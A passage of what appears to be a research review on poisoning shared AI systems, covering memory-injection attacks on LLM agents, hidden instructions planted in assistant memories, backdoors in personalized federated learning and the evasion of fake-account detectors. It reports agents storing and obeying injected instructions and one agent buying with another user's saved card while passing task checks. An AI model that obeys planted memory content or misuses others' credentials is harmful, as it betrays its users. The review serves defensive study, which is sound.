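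These rates come from tests with small memories and a very active attacker. For each pair of patients, drugs or products, the attacker made 15 requests among 50 from other users, or nearly a quarter of the total. The attack also assumes that all users share one memory bank. Dong and colleagues argue that this is common and cite ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting as an example, but that setting concerns training rather than shared memory. They suggest that an attacker could take over someone's account where memories are separate, but that is harder than asking questions.

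They also had GPT-4o screen incoming requests. A screening prompt written for the hospital attack caught 131 of 135 malicious requests about patient records, but none of the malicious requests sent to the shopping or question-answering agents. A general prompt caught 53 of 135 malicious shopping requests, and it flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests about patient records.

### Honest records on the same subject

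MINJA weakens as honest users make more requests, but how much depends on the task. When the number of unrelated requests rose from 25 to 100, the attack's success rate fell from 69% to 31% on patient records but only from 96% to 89% on medications, and it barely changed in shopping. *MEMSAD* found that the attack was diluted 4.6-fold in a memory of 1,000 records.

Honest records about the same subject seem to help much more. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the patient attack on a memory shared by all of a hospital's staff. With GPT-4o-mini and a memory that started empty, the attack succeeded 62% of the time. When the memory started with six honest records, two of which correctly answered other questions about the same patient, the success rate fell below 7%. With a small Llama model, it fell from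 53% to zero. The agent retrieved at most three records, so two honest ones about the right patient could make up most of what it retrieved.

This test used one pair of patients and two attack requests, though doubling the requests made no significant difference. The agent also compared requests letter by letter, whereas many systems compare embeddings. A more persistent attacker might therefore do better. Still, the result suggests that subjects with no legitimate records yet, such as a new patient or project, are easy targets. A designer could store a few verified examples for such subjects before opening the memory to everyone.

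### Which newer attacks cross between users

Several attacks from 2026 have high success rates, but many of them don't involve a second user at all.

The attack in *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) needs only one message. Half of the message is words people typically use about the chosen topic, so that the agent will retrieve it later. The other half is a short string, computed to make the model give a fixed answer wherever the string ends up in the prompt. On a memory system called MemoryOS, the model gave the attacker's answer 76.6% of the time when the agent retrieved the message, and 35.6% of the time overall. On another system, MemGPT, the overall rate was 18.1%. The attack would reach other users wherever they share a memory store with the attacker, but the experiments wrote to and queried a single store and did not compare separate accounts. The attacker also needs the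 parameters of the underlying model or of a closely related one.

InjecMEM works mainly where the system stores messages word for word. Many systems instead extract the important facts and rewrite them, which can destroy a computed string. The attack in *MemPoison* avoids this by using a trigger that looks like a name, since rewriting usually preserves names. It also links the trigger to the false claim in one sentence, so that the system stores them together. Its success rate reached 95%, but only for requests that contain the trigger. According to Wang and colleagues, any member of a shared workspace can plant the record in conversation, but where each user has a separate memory, the attacker has to hide it in a web page, document or email that the target's agent will read.

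*Conartist* (2026), a set of attacks on agents that operate computers, includes a scenario that is certainly cross-user, in which an authorized collaborator changes a shared memory entry and the target's agent later retrieves it. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark of memory poisoning, the false content arrives through a document, a message or an online service, so high scores are evidence about private memories as much as shared ones.

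### Contamination without an attacker

A shared memory can give people wrong answers even if everyone is honest. To measure this, Yang and colleagues used the paired comparison described earlier, here between f(v, x′, R(S, v, x′)) and f(v, x′, R(S′, v, x′)). They wrote 34 harmless conventions that an earlier user might introduce and, using GPT-4o, tested each on up to three later tasks that the agent otherwise got right. The conventions were of three types:

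- **Semantic:** the agent adopts someone's meaning for a term. In one conversation, the agent told a user that Slack's #general channel was reserved for official announcements, and the user agreed. When another user asked for a survey in the channel with the most members, which was #general, the agent posted it in #random.
- **Transformation:** the agent adopts a way of processing data, such as rounding costs to whole numbers.
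- **Procedural:** the agent adopts a way of working. One user agreed to leave out messages with links when counting activity, since these are usually automated. The agent later left them out of another user's count of all messages.

The researchers also tested cleaning each interaction before the agent stores it. A language model rewrites the interaction to keep the task, the facts and the useful steps, and to remove personal preferences and local rules. If the model can't separate the two kinds of information, the agent stores nothing.

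| Share of later runs contaminated, before → after cleaning | Semantic | Transformation | Procedural | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slack, shared conversation | 83% → 0% | 20% → 7% | 67% → 7% | 57% → 6% |
| eICU, shared task records | 89% → 63% | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 71% → 33% |
| MIMIC-III, shared task records | 59% → 28% | 69% → 47% | 44% → 41% | 60% → 41% |

Cleaning nearly solved the problem in Slack because the shared memory contained only conversation, so removing the sentence that stated the convention left no other trace of it. The hospital agent's records also contain the code that answered the earlier question, and the cleaning did not properly remove the convention from that code. If a user had asked for rounded costs, the cleaned record no longer included the request but still included code that rounded them.

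This matters more when the agent copies old code closely. MIMIC-III has 17 tables, and more than half of the test queries had to combine at least three of them. Such queries are hard to write from scratch, so the agent relied more on the stored version and copied its rounding too. In eICU's simpler database, cleaning removed most of this type of contamination.

A better cleaner could find a rounding rule or a date filter, because each is in one identifiable piece of code. A procedure can determine which tables the code joins, in what order, and what it counts, so there may be no single line to remove. Yang and colleagues suggest having the agent write new code from a cleaned description of the task, which would lose some of the time saved by storing solutions. MINJA's hospital records also contain code, so cleaning only their text might leave the redirection in place, though Yang and colleagues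 did not test attacks.

Users would often not notice the errors. In eICU, 98% of the failures before cleaning were confident wrong answers, and in the other 2%, the agent gave no answer. In MIMIC-III, the agent gave no answer in 41% of failures, because altered code for a complicated database is more likely to crash.

### What owner labels, access rules and separate stores stop

The simplest protection is to record whose information each entry contains. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, tested this with passwords, in a simulated world of apps with 99 users. They split the chance of harm into three factors:

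P(harm) = P(exposed) × P(used, if exposed) × P(account changed, if used)

When all users' logins were mixed in one memory store, the agent retrieved someone else's login for 84.7% of the apps it needed but rarely used it. In a harder test, the researchers replaced the user's login for one app with another person's, worded as if it were the user's own. Seven models used that login in 80% to 94% of runs and changed the other person's account in up to 43% of runs. In one run, the agent bought earbuds with the other person's saved card and passed every official check of the task.

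Putting the owner's name in the sentence with the login cut misuse from 92 of 305 runs to 1. Labeling the login with a tag at the end of the line instead eliminated misuse by Grok 4.7 but barely reduced it for Claude Sonnet 5, from 31 of 35 runs to 28. Adding a general instruction to use only the requester's logins also worked less well than naming the owner. However, when the memory held only correct logins, each model completed three to five fewer tasks with the named entries.

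A wrong label brought much of the misuse back, so the owner's name should come from the authenticated session, not the text of the conversation. These experiments had no attacker, and even a correct label doesn't make a record's content true. A MINJA record could correctly name the colleague who caused it and still lead the agent to use patient B's file for requests about patient A. The label would mainly help an administrator find and remove that colleague's other records.

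Access rules go further by deciding which records the agent may retrieve at all. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* states the requirement as

R(q, v, S) ⊆ {m in S : v ∈ scope(m)}

A user's query should return only records whose permitted group includes that user. The survey cites experiments with synthetic users in which separating users' stores, filtering records by owner, and checking ownership after retrieval each prevented one user's records from reaching another.

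Ordinary program code should enforce the rule, because language models apply such rules unreliably. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) found that even state-of-the-art models failed to reliably restrict information to authorized users. *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (Lum and Zhang, 2026) describes a system that enforces the rule in a layer outside the agents. Each memory is private to the agent that wrote it unless marked as shared. In 450 trials, the system never exposed a private memory to another agent.

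Lum and Zhang note that the access rule guarantees that only permitted users can see a memory, but not that the memory is correct, and that it depends on identifying the user correctly. During development, using an agent's own identifier instead of the user's had mixed up different users' data. The rule also lets through whatever authorized colleagues write, so it would stop a MINJA attack from outside the target's group but not one from the same team.

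Giving each user a separate store, with no common records, removes the sharing that MINJA and the honest contamination both rely on. But it also prevents one employee's agent from learning from another employee's experience. A company could keep preferences and definitions separate and pool only reviewed procedures, though it would need to review the stored code as well as the text.

### Planted content in a private memory

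Separate memory stores don't protect against content that enters through the target's own account. Microsoft (2026) described companies exploiting this with "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. The button opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request that asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant complies, it saves that claim in the visitor's private memory, where it can affect later recommendations.

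Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in links sent by email. The senders were real businesses, some in health and finance. Free tools make such buttons easy to add. The counts include all attempts, whether or not they altered an assistant's memory. Microsoft says that success varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier cases.

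Owner labels and access rules would probably not help here, because the request to remember the company comes from the user's own session. The system would correctly attribute it to the user's account.

The content can also come from something the agent reads. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that outside content got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini models to store made-up facts about the user. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, measured both the planting and the later effect. They hid instructions in material such as emails and web pages, then started new sessions in which the user asked about a related subject. This table covers the 36 attacks that used the agent's long-term memory:

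| Model | Instruction stored | Acted on in at least one of five later sessions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8% | 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 22% |
| GLM-5 | 25% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 39% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67% | 53% |

The effect did not fade over the five sessions. Marking the memory as untrusted sometimes made agents less likely to store an instruction, but it rarely stopped them from following one already there. With general advice to be cautious about stored content, Claude stored no instructions and GLM-5 almost none, but Qwen stored more. Xu and colleagues conclude that the software around the model has to control what enters memory and what the agent does with it. For example, it could ask the user to confirm any memory that came from a link, document or message, and show its source.

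One user can alter another's private memory in the same way. In *Is it my preference?* (2026), an attacker's posts on a social platform lead an agent to record the attacker's preferences as its own user's. GPT-5.6 Luna, acting as a reviewer, classified these posts as harmless in all five test scenarios. A colleague could try the same attack through an email or a comment in a shared document, even if the company has given every employee a separate memory.

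## Federated training with personal models

In federated learning, an attacker can join the training and upload a harmful change to the shared model without needing access to anyone's messages or memories. Many federated systems also give each participant a personal version of the model, and researchers disagree about how well that version protects its owner.

Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers, which give each picture one of 10 to 100 labels. The usual attack plants a backdoor by training the model to give a chosen label, such as "airplane", to any picture that contains a certain small pattern, called the trigger. An attack's success rate here is the share of pictures with the trigger that other participants' personal models give the attacker's chosen label.

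### One training round

Qin, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Personalized Federated Learning*, describe a typical round:

1. The server picks some of the devices and sends them the common model.
2. Each device trains the model on its own data.
3. Each device sends back the change in the model's parameters.
4. The server averages the changes, giving more weight to devices with more data, and adds the average to the common model.

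In symbols, the new common model is

w + Σ (n_k / n) Δ_k

where w is the old one, Δ_k is the change from device k, n_k is the number of training examples on that device, and n is the total for the round.

Suppose ten devices with equal amounts of data take part. Nine are honest and leave a certain parameter unchanged, because nothing in their data depends on it. An attacker who controls the tenth can raise the parameter by 0.1 by uploading a change of 1.0, since the average of the ten changes is then 0.1. The server might reject such a large change, but the attacker could upload smaller ones over many rounds, and nothing in the honest devices' data would reverse them.

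With language models, the devices usually exchange only an adapter. *ProtegoFed* (2026) describes rounds in which the server sends out a common adapter and each device trains it.

### Three ways to make the model personal

Each device also adapts the common model to its owner, either during the rounds or after the last one.

| Method | What stays on the device | Where a hostile update enters |
|---|---|---|
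| Private final layer | The layer that turns features into labels | The common layers that turn pictures into features |
| Fine-tuning | A copy of the whole model, which the device trains further | The model from which that training starts |
| Penalty | A separate model that the device trains throughout | The common model toward which the penalty pulls it |

Some systems keep other layers private, such as the normalization layers that rescale numbers inside the network. Federated recommenders can also split the model. *A Scenario-Oriented Survey of Federated Recommender Systems* (Mi, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that train common and private parameters together but upload only the common ones.

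The best-known penalty method is from Li, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Ditto*. Each device looks for the personal model v that minimizes

F(v) + (μ/2) ‖v − w‖²

where F(v) is the model's error on the owner's data and w is the common model. With μ = 0, the device learns alone. With a very large μ, the personal model is the same as the common one.

### The early case for protection

Researchers initially expected personalization to weaken backdoors. Each honest device trains on clean data, so its model should gradually forget what the attacker planted.

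Qin and colleagues tested whether one participant could manipulate another's personalized model in 600 experiments with four kinds of trigger and six personalization methods. They used handwritten characters from 200 participants and small color photographs (CIFAR-10) divided among 100 participants. One participant was an attacker who took part in every tenth round and could alter only their own data, not the training procedure.

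Private final layers worked well against backdoor attacks. The strongest attack succeeded 97.5% of the time against a common model without personalization, but less than 20% of the time when participants had private final layers. The other attacks fell below 10%. Local fine-tuning did not help remove the backdoor, even when each device went through its own data 50 times.

The researchers found that the common layers had still learned to recognize the trigger, but the honest participants' final layers had never learned to connect it with the attacker's label. This suggested that systems without private layers could be defended by replacing the final layer with a random one and training it on the participant's own data. On the larger of two networks, this cut the attack's success rate from 97.5% to 47.2%. Continuing to train the existing final layer instead left the rate at 97.4%.

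Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *FL-PLAS* that private final layers protected image classifiers even when 90% of participants were hostile. But the attacks they tested were standard and similar to one another, and newer attacks are designed specifically to get past the private layer.

### BapFL: planting features that every final layer misreads

*BapFL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains why the older attacks failed. When an attacker's device trains its whole model on poisoned images, its own final layer changes too. The shared layers then learn features that mislead this altered layer but not necessarily other users' final layers.

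BapFL trains the attacker's final layer only on clean pictures and uses the poisoned ones to change the shared layers. At each step it adds random noise to the final layer, so that the features have to work against many slightly different versions of that layer. The shared layers learn to make the features of a picture with the trigger resemble those of a real example of the attacker's chosen class. The honest participants' final layers then mislabel the picture as that class, although no one has tampered with those layers.

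The attack succeeded 94.2% of the time on handwritten digits (MNIST), 80.9% on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and 58.9% on CIFAR-10 when two of the 50 participants were attackers. With one attacker, the rates were 89.7%, 73.7% and 53.5%. These are strong results, but the setup favored the attackers. Only five devices took part in each round, and once the attack began, the attackers were in every round, so two attackers supplied 40% of the updates.

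The attack was weaker when participants had very different data. It succeeded almost 100% of the time when the digits were divided most evenly among participants, but 46.8% of the time when they were divided most unevenly. It should therefore be easier to influence the models of people whose data resemble the attacker's, as in collaborative filtering.

Ye and colleagues tried six defenses on the digits:

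| Defense | BapFL's success | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2% | 98.6% |
| Strict limit on the size of each update | 46.1% | 95.7% |
| Median of the updates | 46.8% | 98.5% |
| Average without the most extreme 40% at each end | 52.9% | 98.5% |
| Average of the updates most similar to each other (Multi-Krum) | 9.2% | 97.1% |
| The same, with an attacker who adapts to it | 70.6% | 97.1% |
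| Fine-tuning on each participant's data | 94.6% | 98.7% |
| New final layer trained on each participant's data | 88.7% | 98.1% |

Multi-Krum looked effective until the attacker limited how much the poisoned training could change the common layers. The researchers had also given it the correct number of attackers, which a real server wouldn't know. A new final layer had helped against the older attacks but did little here, because the common layers already made the trigger resemble genuine data.

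### PFedBA: choosing a trigger that fits the model

*Lurking in the shadows* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested a broader attack, PFedBA, on ten personalization methods. The attack adjusts the trigger as well as the model, so that the model can learn the trigger with little change to its parameters. The researchers simulated 100 participants, ten of them hostile, and the server picked ten participants at random for each round. They used three image datasets and one dataset of network traffic from internet-connected devices (N-BaIoT).

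This table compares PFedBA with an ordinary backdoor attack by the same number of participants. Neither faced any added defenses.

| Personalization | Clothing: ordinary → PFedBA | CIFAR-10: ordinary → PFedBA | Network traffic: ordinary → PFedBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private final layer | 29.1% → 93.3% | 59.8% → 99.4% | 61.0% → 100% |
| Fine-tuning | 49.6% → 97.4% | 43.7% → 98.7% | 92.7% → 100% |
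| Penalty (Ditto) | 38.6% → 94.6% | 60.2% → 99.7% | 95.9% → 100% |

Even the ordinary attack often succeeded despite private final layers, which seems to contradict the results of Qin and colleagues. The likely reason is that the attack was stronger, with ten attackers instead of one. Its trigger on CIFAR-10 was also an 8 × 8 pixel pattern in the middle of the picture, while one of the triggers Qin and colleagues used was only 3 × 3 pixels, in a corner.

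Lyu and colleagues then tested PFedBA against four defenses on the server, including Multi-Krum and an average that leaves out extreme values. In the detailed results for clothing, CIFAR-10 and network traffic, PFedBA succeeded at least 73.8% of the time with every combination of server defense and personalization method. Two other defenses, on the participants' devices, tried to find and remove the trigger. They never brought the success rate below 70% in the tests on clothing and network traffic. The success rate also stayed above 70% in the tests on clothing and CIFAR-10 when the number of attackers was halved to five.

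The attackers needed to control the training on their own devices and pool their data to compute the trigger, but they did not see anyone else's data or know which defenses the system used.

### Why local training doesn't remove it

A short calculation shows when clean data weaken a backdoor. Let g be the gradient of the model's error on the owner's clean data, and b the gradient of its error at producing the attacker's answer. One small training step on the clean data changes the second error by about

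−η g · b

where η is the size of the step. If g and b point in opposite directions, the backdoor weakens. If they are unrelated, their product is zero and the backdoor stays as it was. Clean data contain no examples of the trigger, so they may have little bearing on it.

If g and b point the same way, the owner's training strengthens the backdoor. PFedBA tries to align them by choosing the trigger that minimizes ‖b − g‖. The attackers calculate both gradients from their own data, so the method should work best on people whose clean data produce gradients similar to the attackers'. Without gradient alignment, its success rate on clothing with private final layers fell from over 87% to under 27% against two of the server defenses.

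A trigger can also use real features of the attacker's chosen class, as in *Bad-PFL* (Fan, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A personal model can't easily lose these features, because it needs them to recognize genuine examples of that class.

Birhan, Wesego and colleagues (2026), in *DCInject*, compared this attack with their own, which alters the overall statistics of an image. Ten of the 100 participants were malicious, and all participants kept their normalization layers private. On four image datasets, both attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, and an old, simple patch-trigger attack succeeded 92% to 98% of the time. Private normalization layers therefore gave almost no protection in this setup.

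### The case for Ditto

The strongest evidence that personalization protects honest participants comes from tests of a different kind of attack, which tries to make the model worse at its ordinary work. Li and colleagues tested Ditto against participants who trained on wrong labels, sent random updates, or magnified harmful updates so that they dominated the average. The table shows accuracy for honest participants.

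| Data and attack | Common model | Trained alone | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, no attack | 80.4% | 62.8% | 83.4% |
| Handwriting, wrong labels from 50% of participants | 72.7% | 62.7% | 76.2% |
| Handwriting, magnified updates from 20% | 31.4% | 62.0% | 61.3% |
| Clothing, no attack | 91.1% | 87.6% | 94.3% |
| Clothing, wrong labels from 80% | 75.3% | 87.9% | 90.7% |
| Clothing, magnified updates from 50% | 27.5% | 87.6% | 87.3% |

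Ditto kept much of the benefit of sharing under moderate attacks, and under the worst ones it did about as well as training each device's model alone. Across all the data and attacks, it was about six percentage points more accurate than the best defense for a single shared model. The researchers assumed that each device could tell whether an attack was strong and set μ accordingly, which would be harder in practice. They left backdoors to future work.

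The later results on backdoors don't contradict these, because a penalty treats the two kinds of attack differently. Suppose the common model has the harmful value 1 for some parameter, while the owner's data favor 0. In a simple version of Ditto, the personal value settles at

μ / (1 + μ)

which is 0.09 when μ is 0.1. The owner's data win easily. But if the owner's data have no bearing on the parameter, nothing opposes the penalty, and the personal value eventually reaches 1 however small μ is. A smaller μ only delays this. With a step size of 0.1, a personal value that starts at 0 covers 99% of the distance in 500 steps when μ is 0.1, and 39% when μ is 0.01.

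Qin and colleagues similarly found that reducing μ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the backdoor's success only slightly and made the personal models learn much more slowly. So Ditto can protect people from damage that affects how a model performs on their own data, but not reliably from behavior that their data never trigger.

### What is known about language models

Researchers have tested far fewer attacks on language models trained this way. The survey *Federated Large Language Models* (2025) notes that backdoor studies generally make strong assumptions about the attacker and cover a narrow range of experiments. *FedGraph* (October 2026) still described the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning as underexplored.

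*Safe-FedLLM* (2026) reports that jointly trained adapters are highly vulnerable to hostile participants and that traditional statistical defenses fail to protect them. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) cites a study by Zhao and colleagues in which the participants were honest but some of their data were poisoned. Poisoning less than 10% of the training data was enough for the attack to succeed more than 85% of the time. Defenses that look for hostile participants missed the attack because all the participants were honest.

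These results concern the shared adapter. Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether a behavior planted through joint training survives in other people's private adapters.

### A private adapter on a jointly trained base

*SecureGate* (2026) describes a design in which each organization combines a shared language model with a small private adapter. A personal assistant could work the same way. The evidence for what such an adapter would protect against is indirect and comes mostly from the image experiments.

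A private adapter would probably behave more like fine-tuning than like a private final layer. In an image classifier, every label has to pass through the final layer, so a final layer trained on the owner's own data can break the link between the trigger and the attacker's answer. An adapter usually adds a correction to a base that contains the whole link. Unless the owner's data include the trigger together with a good answer, training doesn't push the adapter to cancel the attacker's answer. Deleting the adapter and training a new one wouldn't help, since the planted behavior is in the base.

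The adapter could still correct changes that its owner's data contradict. If joint training made the assistant more flattering, a user who regularly chooses blunt answers would give the adapter plenty of evidence against the change. But that user's data would probably contain nothing to counter a change that made the assistant recommend a particular clinic to people with a rare illness.

Attackers in federated training also avoid the main handicap of those who can only vote, because they supply both the prompts and the answers and can write a false answer directly. They could also try to use the target's name as a trigger, as in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, which did not involve federated training.

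The number of attackers needed in a large product is uncertain. In most of the image experiments, between 4% and 10% of participants were hostile, which would mean 40,000 to 100,000 accounts in a system with a million users. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) argues that a realistic attacker participates only occasionally and sees only the common model. But Qin and colleagues needed only one participant to plant a backdoor in a common model, with poisoned pictures that made up 0.55% of the training data. In a company with 100 employees, that participant could be a colleague.

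A provider can make recovery easier by leaving the base model out of joint training and keeping all jointly trained weights in a separate, shared adapter. If the shared adapter contains a planted behavior, the provider can remove that adapter without deleting anyone's private one. The private adapters may then need retraining, because they learned to work with the shared adapter.

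## Detecting accounts that manipulate the pool

A provider can delete false records and retrain a model without them, but first it has to find the accounts that supplied them. In their survey of attacks on recommender systems, Wang and colleagues divide defenses into filtering out poisoned data before training and training in a way that tolerates it. A provider that relies on filtering can work through five steps, starting with the cheapest:

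1. Make accounts costly to open.
2. Examine each account separately.
3. Look for groups of accounts that behave alike.
4. Measure what the suspicious accounts do to the model.
5. Remove their data and retrain.

Most of the published tests concern recommender systems, so applying them to an assistant's votes or memories involves some inference.

### Making accounts costly

Automated bot checks are a weak barrier. Chatbot Arena is a website that publicly ranks language models by votes. Visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site used Cloudflare and Google's reCAPTCHA to keep bots out, but *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) reports that the researchers' program got past both, sent 100 queries and voted successfully. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), the site's team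 and other researchers model what such an attack costs and study ways to prevent it.

A cost per account deters an attacker less when the attack needs few accounts. If verifying a phone number costs $2, an attacker pays $20,000 for 10,000 accounts but only $4 for the two fake accounts in the film example.

### Signals and their innocent explanations

Many detectors measure how far an account's ratings are from the consensus. A common measure, which Huang (2023), in *Single-User Injection for Invisible Shilling Attack against Recommender Systems*, defines along with nine others, is

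RDMA = (1/n) Σ |r_i − a_i| / m_i

where n is the number of items the account has rated, r_i is its rating of item i, a_i is the item's average rating and m_i is the number of ratings the item has received. Dividing by m_i makes disagreement count most on items that few people have rated, which are also the easiest to manipulate.

Suppose a fake account gives 5 stars to a film with ten ratings that average 2. It also rates 19 popular films, each with 1,000 ratings, half a star from their averages. The account's RDMA is about 0.015, compared with 0.0005 for an account that rated only popular films in this way.

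Each of the main signals also has an innocent explanation:

| Signal | Possible attack | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings far from the consensus | An account that promotes or demotes an item | Unusual taste |
| High correlation with many users | Fake profiles made from averages or popular items | Very ordinary taste |
| Many ratings of one item in a short time | A batch of accounts under one person's control | A new release or a news story |
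| Near-identical histories | A copy of the target's history | A couple, or students with the same reading list |
| Votes concentrated on a few odd prompts | An attempt to teach the model a false claim | A specialist testing the assistant on their own subject |

The last signal follows from the attack by Hillel and colleagues, which would leave many similar prompts with opposite votes on opposite answers.

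A provider can check whether a suspicious group of accounts has changed recommendations by training the model without the group and comparing the results. The accounts' behavior alone does not show this. If leaving out 30 accounts removes one obscure product from thousands of lists and changes little else, the group is worth investigating. The influence functions described earlier approximate this comparison with less computation. Huang used them to score every real user in a dataset in order to design an attack.

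Closing an account does not change a model already trained on its data, so the provider also has to retrain. Retraining may be routine for a recommender, but with a language model trained on votes, the provider might have to go back to a version from before the suspicious votes.

### A statistical, a graph-based and a language-model detector

Chichani, Golwala and colleagues (2018), in *Advancing Recommender Systems by Mitigating Shilling Attacks*, describe a simple statistical detector that calculates the correlation between every two users' ratings and flags anyone whose correlation with many others is at least 0.95. In their experiments, "many" meant 10% of the number of real users, or about 94 accounts for a dataset of 943 users. They say that an attack with fewer fake accounts would not affect the recommender, but this is wrong for an attack on one person, since two copies changed the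 prediction in the film example.

Benchmarks more often test detectors that use principal component analysis (PCA) to compress users' histories into a few numbers, then look for abnormal accounts. GAGE turns a graph of accounts into embeddings and clusters them to find groups that act together. CBS tracks how anomalous behavior spreads between accounts and items.

These methods use only data on who rated what. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) adds a language model that reads item titles and descriptions. The first stage flags accounts that are unusually similar to another account or that concentrate on unpopular items. In the second stage, the language model judges whether each flagged history makes sense as one person's choices. The researchers first used Llama-3-70B, a large open model, to score each account from 1 to 5. They then trained a much smaller model, also called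 SemanticShield, to classify accounts as "real" or "fake".

They tested the detectors against six attacks, with one fake account for every 100 real ones. The table shows averages over the attacks. Precision, the share of flagged accounts that are fake, can be calculated from the other two figures.

| Detector | Films: fakes caught | Honest users flagged | Precision | Clothing: fakes caught | Honest users flagged | Precision |
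|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 21% | 16.8% | 1% | 26% | 31.7% | 1% |
| GAGE | 40% | 24.9% | 2% | 89% | 6.5% | 12% |
| CBS | 95% | 1.6% | 37% | 77% | 1.8% | 30% |
| Llama-3-70B | 93% | 0.7% | 56% | 92% | 2.3% | 29% |
| SemanticShield | 100% | 0.07% | 93% | 99.7% | 0.5% | 66% |

Detection rates differed widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. In the film data, GAGE caught every account with a bandwagon profile and none with a random one. SemanticShield's results were far more consistent, but it had been trained on examples of the same six attacks. It also caught 97% to 100% of the fake accounts from two attacks that were not in its training data. None of the eight attacks was designed to choose items that a language model would rate as convincing.

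Results for the same method also vary greatly between studies. Against the PoisonRec attack on the larger MovieLens dataset, the PCA detector tested by Li and colleagues caught no fake accounts, while another PCA detector tested by Nguyen and colleagues caught 75%. In the *RecAD* benchmark by Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), a PCA detector never caught more than 6% of the fakes, and at most 17% of the accounts it flagged were fake. A provider therefore has to test a detector on its own data.

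### Why most flagged accounts may be honest

Suppose 100 of a service's 100,000 accounts are fake, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of honest users. It flags 90 fake accounts and 999 honest ones. Only 8% of the flagged accounts are fake, although the detector classifies 99% of all accounts correctly.

If the provider automatically removed every marked account, it would remove 11 honest users for each fake one and still miss ten fakes. For nine out of ten removals to be correct, the detector could wrongly mark only about 0.01% of honest users. Even SemanticShield's very low error rate on films, 0.07%, would here put 70 honest users among 170 marked accounts. At its error rate on clothing, SemanticShield would mark about 510 honest users.

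Published precision is often high because the test data contain so many fakes. In *RecAD*, the best detector overall learned from labeled examples, and about 90% of the accounts it flagged were fake. But the published figures imply that the test had about two fake accounts for every three honest ones. The detector flagged more than 5% of the honest users. At that rate, if only 100 of 100,000 accounts were fake, less than 2% of the flagged accounts would be fake.

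Tests of detectors for hijacked language-model agents have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets. If only 2% of cases were attacks, most alerts from one released monitor would be false.

A second detector helps if its errors differ from the first's. In the example, if the errors were independent, a second detector with the same error rates would also flag 81 of the 90 fakes but only about ten of the 999 honest users. In practice the errors probably overlap, since both detectors may flag an honest user with unusual taste.

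It is therefore better to use a flag to select an account for review than to close it. Until the review is finished, the provider can leave the account open and exclude its data from the next round of training, which is easy to reverse. Reviewing 1,089 accounts by hand is feasible, but the same error rates would produce more than a million flags on a service with 100 million accounts.

### How attackers adapt

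The simplest adaptation is to add ordinary activity. If the fake account in the RDMA example rated 199 popular films instead of 19, its score would fall from 0.015 to 0.002, even with the same false rating. On Chatbot Arena, a simple way to rig the rankings is to vote for one model whenever it appears and otherwise abstain or vote for a tie. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) notes that a check for repeated votes catches this, but that voting randomly on the other models evades it. Filtering out votes that disagreed with the models' usual win rates weakened the strongest strategies, but they still raised the chosen model by more than six places.

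Attackers can also copy a real user. *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection* (Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur, 2026) tested detectors that examine the embeddings a recommender has learned. A detector's score is how often it rates a random fake account as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 50% is no better than chance. On film data, detectors scored 94% to 100% against invented profiles, but 48% to 51% when each fake account copied a real user's history and added one to three promoted films. The same kind of attack lowered scores from 99% to 81% on musical instruments and only from 88% to 85% on a DVD review site.

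Swarup and colleagues trace the failure to the embeddings. Their graph-based recommender uses only the list of items each person rated, not the ratings themselves, and gives people with similar histories similar embeddings. They prove that if a representation discards whatever distinguishes fake accounts from real ones, no detector that uses only that representation can do better than chance.

The copies were still easy to find in the raw data. One check divides the number of items two accounts share by the total number of different items across both accounts. A copy of a 100-film history with two films added scores 100/102, or 98%. This check scored 92% to 97% in all the copying tests, but it also flags the honest user whose history the attacker copied. One film test had 91 fake accounts, and 90 honest users had one of those fakes as their closest match. In an attack on one person, the copied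 user may be the target, so automatically removing flagged accounts could delete the target's data along with the attacker's. The dates of the ratings might show which account is the copy.

Attackers can also change their behavior during the attack. In the attack by Nguyen and colleagues, a coordinating agent rests or replaces fake accounts when the platform seems to be discounting their ratings. The researchers tested five detectors on five datasets:

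| Attack | Fakes caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Three earlier attacks | 57% to 92% | 80% to 95% |
| The coordinated attack | 26% to 35% | 32% to 38% |

Even these figures may overstate how well the detectors work. For the coordinated attack, the published accuracy, precision and share of fakes caught are consistent only if about half of the tested accounts were fake. Flagging accounts at random would then have been right about half the time, while the detectors were right about a third of the time.

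### One patient account aimed at one person

An attacker who needs only one account avoids most of these checks. The account costs almost nothing to open, it isn't part of a group that could be detected, and months of ordinary activity can hide one false rating or record. In a workplace, the attacker may be a colleague whose account is genuine and whose earlier contributions were all honest.

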